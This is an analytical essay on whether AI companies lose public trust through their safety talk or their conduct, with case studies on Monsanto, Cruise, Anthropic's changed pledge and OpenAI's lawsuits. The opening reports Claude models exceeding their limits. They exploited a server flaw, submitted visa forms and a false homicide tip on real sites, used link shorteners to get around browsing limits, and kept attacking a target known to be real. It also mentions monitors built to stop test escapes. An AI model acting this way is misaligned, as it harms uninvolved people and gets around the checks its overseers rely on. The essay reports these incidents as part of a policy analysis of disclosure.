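On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. The forms included 20 visa applications to the US State Department, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White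 House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

Another form was a tip about a homicide in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in tips. Claude wrote that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out on 28 September.

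| | AISI's hacking test | Visa applications | False homicide tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 25 to 28 July | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| When those running the model found out | 28 July | Late September | 28 September |
| Who told those affected, and when | AISI, by early August | Anthropic, on 8 October | Anthropic, on 7 October |
| How those affected responded | GitHub, which hosts the software project, helped remove what the agents had left behind | An official said that nobody had processed the applications or hacked the department's systems | The police called the delay unacceptable |

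AISI said it would no longer allow internet access by default, and would monitor tests as they ran and check that agents could solve a task in the intended way. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met certain security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that stops a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. After the October incidents, the company began changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

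### The fault, the delay and the test

An incident like the false tip can reduce trust in a company because of the fault itself, the delay in reporting it, or the fact that a test meant to make AI safer caused it. The Philadelphia police complained about the fault and the delay. They said their own filters had limited the effects but didn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. They put the delay "in detecting and reporting" the incident at two months.

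Being slow to detect a problem and being slow to report it are separate failings. Anthropic told the police 81 days after Claude sent the tip, but it apparently didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days. It then took nine days to report it. Most of the delay is therefore evidence of poor monitoring, though someone who hears only that it lasted 81 days may suspect a cover-up. AISI, by contrast, raised the alarm within three days of the first misbehaviour and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, although it admitted that better monitoring would have caught the problem sooner.

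The White House also complained about both Anthropic's incidents and the delay in reporting them. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems and warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate late notification.

Those who mentioned the testing were mostly commentators. Willison (2026) stressed that AISI had accidentally attacked other organisations while evaluating models with their safety filters off. Landymore described the false tip as collateral damage from the way companies test their models. The police came close to the same objection when they asked for safeguards to stop such incidents from affecting the city's systems without its knowledge, since nobody in Philadelphia had agreed to take part in a test.

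The testing may deserve more attention than it got, because thorough testing is a common reason to trust a company, and it will reassure people less if the tests can harm strangers. But this objection applies much better to AISI's evaluation than to the false tip, which came from practice tasks that apparently had little to do with safety. AISI is a government body with nothing to sell, so the objection isn't only a reason to distrust companies.

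These statements don't show what the public thought. Nobody seems to have measured trust in Anthropic just before and after the October report, and a police department that received a false tip through its website isn't representative of the public.

Anthropic also had little chance to break the news itself. It told the police first and planned to publish its report two days later, but the police spoke to the press before the report came out. Many people therefore first heard about the tip from an angry police department. The report did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic said it withheld the names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because some had asked it to. Those are good reasons, and a company ought to tell the people it has affected before it tells everyone else, but doing so gives them time to break the news first.

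Anthropic still deserves some credit for honesty. The police knew nothing about the tip, which was in the website's spam, and they would probably never have connected it with Anthropic. A company that cared only about its reputation might well have left it there. The public report is weaker evidence of honesty, because the police and several government agencies already knew when Anthropic published it.

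The wording of an admission may also affect how people take it. Anthropic's October report said that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". That was a fair description of the consequences, but the police could easily hear it as an excuse. The company was blunter about AISI's test, calling Claude's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

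A company can also publish enough evidence for others to dispute its conclusions. In a September assessment of incidents in its own tests, Anthropic argued that Claude's misbehaviour had stayed within a narrow scope. But it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic published the transcript, so outsiders could judge whether the scope was narrow.

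### When silence pays

Suppose a company loses d points of public trust if it admits a fault and e points if someone else exposes it, and that the probability of exposure is q. If the company cares only about trust, it will admit the fault when

d < q × e

Research on "stealing thunder", or admitting a fault before others reveal it, suggests that a company loses less trust by admitting a fault than by being exposed. If admission lowers trust by 4 points and exposure lowers it by 10 (invented figures), admitting the fault preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above 40%. An AI company whose model misbehaves in a private test may face a much smaller risk than that, and so have little to gain in trust by admitting the fault.

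The public also sees only the faults that companies report, which can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose one company's models cause 10 incidents in a year, and it searches its records thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them all. A rival's models cause 30, but it barely looks, finds three and publishes those. Anyone comparing the published numbers will conclude that the first company is more dangerous, though its models caused a third as many incidents. If customers and regulators respond to those numbers, they will punish companies for looking for faults as well as for disclosing them.

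Some economists are more optimistic that companies will disclose bad news, but Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people are not suspicious enough of silence to make this happen. In theory, if people know that a company has information and could prove it, they should take silence as a sign of bad news. The companies with the least to hide will then speak up, which makes the remaining silence look worse, until nearly everyone has disclosed. In Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. Players with low numbers often said nothing and benefited because the others guessed too high.

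The players in the game at least knew that there was a number, whereas an outsider often can't tell whether a silent AI company is hiding incidents, hasn't looked for any, or has none. This uncertainty gives AI companies an additional advantage. It would help if they published what they found, how many tests they searched, and how they searched them, because eight incidents in 100,000 tests may be better news than three in 1,000.

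### What mandatory reporting changes

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". But Curi and colleagues note that the task force didn't explain in its statement how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

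Both policies make silence less attractive. If F is the additional cost of getting caught after failing to report, a company will now admit a fault when

d < q × (e + F)

With the same figures as before and a 20% chance of exposure, F has to be more than 10 points, so the penalty would have to do more harm than the exposure itself. A smaller penalty would be enough if inspectors or evaluators inside the company raised the chance of exposure. Limiting liability would instead reduce d, or at least the part that comes from lawsuits and fines.

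Aviation offers good evidence that removing punishment encourages people to report their mistakes. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who did so risked prosecution and bad press. A new law then made it an offence not to report incidents, but let controllers report them confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the air traffic service, wrote that it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Incidents are very unlikely to have increased that much in a year, so nearly all the extra reports must have been of incidents that controllers would previously have kept quiet about. However, because the law combined compulsion with protection, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

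American pilots needed protection from punishment, but not compulsion, to report their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to use it because the same agency could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received around two million reports. It does not protect people who report crimes or accidents, so they can't use a report to escape responsibility for serious harm.

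A legal duty to report harm doesn't ensure that hospitals report it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that 12% of the harmful events suffered by hospital patients met state requirements for reporting, but that hospitals reported only 1% of all harmful events. The inspectors thought this was mostly because hospitals failed to recognise the events, rather than because they deliberately concealed them. A law that requires companies to report only what they find still gives them a reason not to look. Anthropic couldn't have reported the false tip during the 72 days when it didn't know about it. So a reporting law for AI would also need to require companies to monitor their models.

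Admitting faults also sometimes does organisations less harm than they fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about mistakes and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits then fell by about two-thirds, from 2.13 to 0.75 for every 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. But it evidently didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to expect.

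California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The reports are confidential, and the state publishes anonymised summaries. The system should help officials notice dangers without penalising the companies that report most, but it can't help the public decide which company to trust. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, and the false tip would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

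Publishing every company's figures would give people more information but bring back the penalty, and might make companies avoid situations where something could go wrong. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, David Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals began to favour healthier patients and that sicker ones did worse. An AI company could similarly improve its figures by running demanding tests less often. Anthropic's decision to cut live web access will prevent further false tips, but the company will also learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites before its customers do.

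## Whether the company's words or its conduct cause the distrust

When a company admits a fault and trust falls, people may be reacting to the fault or to the admission. The same uncertainty applies to advertisements and promises. Companies usually start talking about safety when something else is already going wrong, so people often blame the talk for a decline in trust that began before it.

### Monsanto's £1 million campaign

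In June 1998 the GM seed company Monsanto began a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. It said it wanted to encourage public debate, and Monbiot (1998) noted in *Counter-spun* that it even printed the address of Greenpeace's website. BioWorld later reported on private polling by Greenberg Research for Monsanto, which had leaked to Greenpeace. The share of people in Britain who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% by September 1998. Farmers Weekly's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the starting figure as 35%.

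The following March, Monsanto admitted that its campaign had backfired, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999). Its president, Hendrik Verfaillie, said that some consumer groups and environmental activists had outsmarted the company. Its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that Monsanto seemed to have "irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded". The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes* reported the speech as a shock. But the executives didn't know what the public would have thought without the advertisements, and admitting defeat was also a way to start repairing relations with their critics.

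Monsanto had seen the danger in advance. When it hired an advertising agency, Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* described its dilemma as whether reassuring people would give them new fears. According to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller had also advised the European biotechnology industry to stay out of arguments about health and the environment, because people thought companies were only after profit. The firm wanted regulators and politicians to defend the food instead. That might not have worked either, because one of the leaked memos, quoted in edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, said that support for Monsanto's products fell when focus groups were told that British food safety agencies had approved the seed.

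Arthur (1998), in *Focus*, blamed the advertisements partly for drawing people's attention to the GM food already on their shelves, and reported that opposition to such food rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it. Greenberg's polling on the term "genetic modification" shows that negative views were already rising before the advertisements. They rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, just before the campaign, and reached 50% in September.

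So negative views had already risen by 8 points in seven months, or about 1.1 points a month. During the next four months they rose by 6 points, or 1.5 a month. If the earlier pace had continued, the September figure would have been

44 + 4 × (8/7) ≈ 48.6

The real figure was only about 1.4 points higher than the projection. That is a tenth of the year's rise, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the extra rise may not have happened at all. The projection also assumes that the trend would have continued in a straight line, which nobody can check. If opposition had been about to level off, the campaign could have raised it by more than 1.4 points.

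GM food also faced public attacks that summer. Prince Charles criticised it in the *Daily Telegraph* on 8 June, within days of the launch, and protesters in white suits destroyed test crops in front of television cameras. The public was also still angry about mad cow disease, which the government had said was no danger to people until it admitted in 1996 that it probably was. Greenberg thought this had damaged people's faith in scientists, companies and regulators. It helps explain why people were so suspicious in 1997, but it can explain why they became more suspicious in 1998 only if it made them readier to believe the new criticism.

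Greenberg also wrote a parallel memo on Germany called *The Maturing Crisis*, which suggests that Monsanto was in trouble there as well. European Union surveys found that support for GM food fell in most member countries between 1996 and 1999. This makes it less likely that a set of British newspaper advertisements was the main cause. However, Monsanto also promoted GM food elsewhere in Europe, so the other countries aren't a clean comparison.

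The leaked memos contain further evidence that the advertisements did not turn their readers against GM food. According to edie, Monsanto aimed them at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. Greenberg found growing support for GM food among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", while everyone else was turning against it. Monsanto was lobbying some of these people directly, so the advertisements may not have caused the growing support. But if the advertisements had backfired badly, their intended readers should have been among the first to turn against GM food.

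Monsanto's conduct is at least as good an explanation. From 1996 its GM soya reached Britain mixed with ordinary soya, which went into about 60% of processed food, and the company insisted that nobody could separate the two, so shoppers couldn't avoid it. A British retailer told Greenberg's interviewers that the message to the public had in effect been "Here it is, lump it." Arthur thought people mainly wanted a choice, and that the advertising made things worse by reminding them that Monsanto hadn't given them one. On this account, the advertisements did harm because of Monsanto's conduct, and might have been received much better from a company that had labelled its soya.

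Some of the campaign's claims were also wrong. In August 1999 Monsanto apologised after Britain's advertising regulator upheld four complaints about the campaign (Monsanto, 1999). The company had claimed, for instance, to have tested GM food for 20 years, but had shown evidence for only 16. The ruling came too late to affect the 1998 polls.

### What Americans thought of AI in 2026

Gioino's claim that talk of safety has turned people against AI companies also depends on polls without a comparison group. The polls leave little doubt that Americans have a low opinion of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen respondents. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac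 that AI would do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup's figures in May were 39% and 9%, but Gallup also let people answer that the harm and the good were equal, and 52% did.

People worry about extreme dangers as well as everyday ones. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

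Most of these questions measure perceived risk or general feelings about the technology. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring trust. It found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. But "businesses" includes banks and supermarkets that use AI, and the answers don't show whether people trust Anthropic less because it talks about danger.

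### Undelivered benefits or too many warnings

In the August post that Willison quotes, Dario Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of always planning some new way to cheat them. He considered the failure to deliver AI's benefits the most accurate criticism of AI companies, and delivering them the most likely way to repair trust. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei thinks honesty about risks damages trust no more than ignoring them does, and may damage it less.

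The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports a good objection from an OpenAI employee. Drug companies constantly deliver new treatments, yet they are still among the least trusted businesses. People judge them on prices, lobbying, secrecy and who gets the benefits, and will probably judge AI companies the same way. An AI system that cured a cancer might therefore make people much keener on AI without making them trust the company that owns it, especially if the treatment was expensive.

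Amodei also has an obvious interest in concluding that his own warnings did no harm. But the polls don't show that he is wrong. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who were more concerned than excited in each year since 2021:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

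Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and tens of millions of people tried it over the following months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The product, the warnings or the news coverage of both could have caused the jump.

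Pew's figure barely moved over the three years after 2023, although executives kept issuing warnings and failing to deliver the most impressive benefits. That is a problem for both explanations. Perhaps the people who were easiest to worry had all become worried by 2023. In Gallup's polling, by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, even though the warnings continued, then rose to 39% in 2026.

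The fall in trust that Gioino cites from Gallup can't be a reaction to Anthropic's advertisement with the tombstones, because Gallup finished its survey on 11 May and the advertisement appeared in July. Pew also finished its survey before then, on 28 June. The fall could still be a reaction to earlier warnings.

Trends are much less useful for separating causes that arrive together. Young adults became more negative than any other group in Gallup's survey. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13. They seem to be worried about their own prospects, which would be a reaction to what companies are doing. But Amodei had also predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, a prediction he later toned down. A graduate who can't find work may be reacting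 to the job market, the prediction or both.

Data centres are a clearer example of conduct. According to Fortune (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, later moved to restrict data centres. People who live near a planned data centre can object to its noise or electricity use even if they have never heard an executive talk about extinction.

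The best case for blaming warnings comes from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported 142 million views on X, but also that the AI companies were already in a panic about public opinion before this. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken later that month, from 18 to 21 September. Fortune suggests an "availability cascade", which is the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

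This is suggestive, but YouGov's respondents choose to join its panel, and Roser left such polls out because they can be badly biased. The poll also found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump had called the fears a hoax a few days before, so Republicans may have been responding more to him than to Coxon. Coxon had also left the company, and a resignation is a very different message from an advertisement in which a company presents itself as careful, even if both mention the same danger.

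In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup also found that people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). AI companies haven't cured cancer in any of these countries, so the absence of a cure can't explain the differences between them. Smaller benefits might explain them, since a chatbot's medical advice is more useful to someone who can't easily see a doctor. Americans may also hear more of the warnings, but they differ from people elsewhere in too many other ways for the comparison to show what causes their distrust.

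The polls support neither Gioino's claim nor Amodei's very well. The experiments on precautionary messages about phone radiation suggest that words can raise perceived risk slightly, an effect that is hard to detect in a yearly poll.

### How a promise makes bad conduct worse

A company's words can also affect trust by giving people a standard to judge it by. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied this in three experiments on corporate hypocrisy, the impression that a firm claims to be something it isn't. Participants read about a company's policy on social responsibility and about behaviour that conflicted with it.

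The first experiment varied the order in which people read a company's statement and learned about its behaviour. Some read the statement first, as they would if a firm had advertised its principles and then broken them. Others read about the behaviour first. Both groups thought the firm hypocritical, but the group that read the statement first thought it more so. People who saw more hypocrisy thought the firm less socially responsible, and this lowered their overall opinion of it. Wagner and colleagues concluded that such statements can do a company more harm than good.

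The second experiment found that a company could reduce this risk by changing how abstract its policy statement was. The third tested inoculation, in which people hear a mild form of the criticism in advance, and found that it reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the company's statement or its conduct came first. Neither remedy requires the company to behave better. A firm could avoid looking hypocritical by making a promise too vague for anyone to show that it had been broken, but such a promise would tell the public very little.

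People may dislike hypocrisy because it misleads them. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, reports four studies of individuals. Someone who condemned bad behaviour seemed more moral than someone who only claimed to behave well. But participants judged people who secretly did what they had condemned more harshly than liars. For example, they thought worse of a character who condemned illegal music downloads and then made them than of one who falsely denied making them. Participants were much kinder to "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. According to Medical Xpress (2017), they thought honest hypocrites no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it.

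These experiments used short descriptions, and a made-up firm's broken policy does not harm the reader. The pattern is still plausible for real companies. British Nuclear Fuels had advertised its openness for more than a decade when it emerged that its staff had falsified records.

The research also shows why "words or conduct" can be the wrong choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that trust in a company on a scale from 0 to 100 depends on both:

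| | The company keeps to the standard | The public learns that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It promised nothing | 50 | 40 |
| It promised to keep to the standard | 54 | 34 |

If the public catches a company breaking a promise, trust falls by 20 points, from 54 to 34. The same conduct without a promise would have lowered trust by 10 points. Someone who saw only the 20-point fall couldn't tell how much of it the promise had caused, and the company would be wrong to conclude that it should never have promised anything.

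A promise gains the company 4 points if nobody catches it breaking it and loses 6 if somebody does. If q is the chance of being caught, the promise pays when

4 × (1 − q) > 6 × q

or when q is below 40%. A careful company with a 10% chance of being caught gains 3 points on average, while a careless one with a 60% chance loses 2. The penalty for hypocrisy therefore makes promises worth listening to, because careless companies have a reason not to make them. But if outsiders discover only a third of the careless company's failures, its chance of being caught falls to 20%, and it gains 2 points by promising too.

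### Cruise

In July 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* and several local papers with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers." *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that Cruise said that its cars never drove distracted, drowsy or drunk, and that 42,795 Americans had died in crashes the year before. The ad's critics included a former head of the federal road safety agency.

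On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The pedestrian landed under a Cruise car, which dragged her 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permit later that month and accused its executives of trying to conceal what had happened, according to ETA's *Humans make terrible drivers*. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide a few days later, and its chief executive soon left.

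Cruise at first said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the video, but poor internet connections had often interfered, and nobody had pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, had defended the cars' driving, telling analysts that they had "far fewer collisions than human drivers" (Hull and Welch, 2023).

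Barra may have been right about the collisions, but that wouldn't have helped much, because the concealment raised doubts about the company's honesty rather than about how well its cars drove, which was the subject of the advertisement. Cruise hadn't broken a specific promise, so the case fits the hypocrisy research only loosely. But the public mostly had to rely on the company's own account of its safety record, and after October people had much less reason to trust it.

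The advertisement probably made the story more embarrassing for Cruise, but California would almost certainly have suspended its permit anyway. Waymo also told the public that its cars were safer than human drivers, yet it kept its permits and expanded, so it is hard to blame talk of safety for what happened to Cruise.

The wider effect on trust is less clear. The American Automobile Association found that 9% of drivers trusted self-driving cars both in early 2023, before the advertisement, and in early 2024, after the crash. But trust was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

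### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development and release of its models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026, the company announced a new version without that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

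The company's reason was that other developers hadn't followed. It argued that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this argument, and Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy relies more on transparency. By July it had reached version 3.4, which has sections on public risk reports, outside reviews and commitments that depend on what competitors do (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

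The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023. Rivals were always likely to keep training if Anthropic stopped, and a promise to pause would have mattered most in that situation. If a company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it seems likely to hurt it, an insincere company can make the same promise with little to lose. People who had trusted Anthropic more because of the pledge had good reason to trust it somewhat less in February.

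Anthropic at least changed the pledge openly, before anyone had caught the company breaking it, which makes it more like one of Jordan's honest hypocrites than like Cruise. In November, with no pledge requiring it, the company delayed training its next model by six weeks. Someone who followed only its promises in 2026 would have thought it was becoming less careful, though its training schedule might have suggested the opposite. Neither showed whether Anthropic will stop when stopping means losing its lead, which the old pledge was supposed to settle.

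Most Americans had probably never heard of the policy, so the change is unlikely to explain much of the distrust in the polls. The change may matter more to the engineers, researchers and business customers whom Gioino describes as the audience for Anthropic's warnings, but nobody seems to have measured their trust before and after it.

### OpenAI's researchers and the eight lawsuits

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were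 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for the kind of openness it was promising the public. The hypocrisy research suggests that it would then lose more trust than a company that had made no such promise would lose for the same dismissals. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary rule, and the researchers' work on safety was a coincidence. Outsiders can't check either account, but they can reasonably lower their trust a little, because a company that wanted to silence its safety staff would be more likely to dismiss three of them at once than one that didn't. The researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared the episode had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen whatever OpenAI intended, and it would make the company's future statements about safety less reliable.

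Five days later, eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive customers, so what OpenAI said matters as well as what its product did. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that the company "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it causes these harms (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

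OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The lawsuits are about the conversations that go wrong, so this figure is not an answer to them, even if it is accurate.

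No court has decided these cases. The attorneys general are elected politicians, seven of them Republicans, and they may have sued partly because voters already distrusted AI companies. If so, the lawsuits result partly from distrust and may also add to it.

The lawsuits also show why an AI company can't just follow the airlines and stop talking about safety. If OpenAI had never called ChatGPT safe, Iowa's claim that it lied would be weaker, but the complaints about harm would remain. A company that says nothing can also be accused of hiding risks. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. If the states win, false reassurance will cost companies more, and the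 reassurance they still offer will be stronger evidence.

### How to separate words from conduct

A good study would vary what people hear from a company while its conduct stayed the same. Television advertising makes this possible because companies can buy it separately in each of the 210 US television markets. Anthropic could run its next safety campaign in 105 of them, chosen at random, and researchers could survey the same people in all 210 before the campaign, just after it and some months later. Anthropic's models, data centres and lobbying would be the same for everyone, so any difference between the two groups of markets larger than chance could produce would come from the advertising.

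With 100 people in each market, such a study could detect a difference of about 2.5 percentage points in the share who trust the company, assuming that answers within a market are only slightly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.01). It would have tested Monsanto's campaign much better than a national poll, because Prince Charles and mad cow disease would have affected both groups of cities.

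News of a policy or a delay reaches the whole country at once, so here the researchers would have to vary the timing. A company could agree to publish its next risk report in a randomly chosen week out of the next ten, while a polling firm interviewed a new sample of people every day. One report wouldn't prove much, because other news that week might also affect trust. Over twenty or thirty announcements by several companies, the effects of other news should average out. Companies couldn't do this with an urgent warning, which they ought to publish immediately.

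Researchers can randomise who hears about things a company has already done, since they cannot ethically arrange for companies to misbehave at random. They could divide a panel into four groups, with one reading a company's actual safety promises, another reading an accurate account of conduct that conflicts with them, a third reading both and the last reading neither. If the promises make the conduct look worse, the third group should trust the company less than the separate effects of the two texts, combined, would predict.

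Testing whether the company's words and conduct have an extra effect in combination takes about four times as many people as a simple comparison of two groups. Detecting an extra effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 3,100 people. Participants who already know about the conduct would weaken the result, so the researchers should ask participants beforehand what they know, and choose events that few people have heard of, such as the change to Anthropic's pledge.

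The study should also include a company that kept its promises. If reading an accurate record lowered trust in the companies that broke their promises and raised it in the one that kept them, people would be responding to conduct. If it lowered trust in all of them equally, the companies would have grounds to complain that the public punishes any mention of safety.
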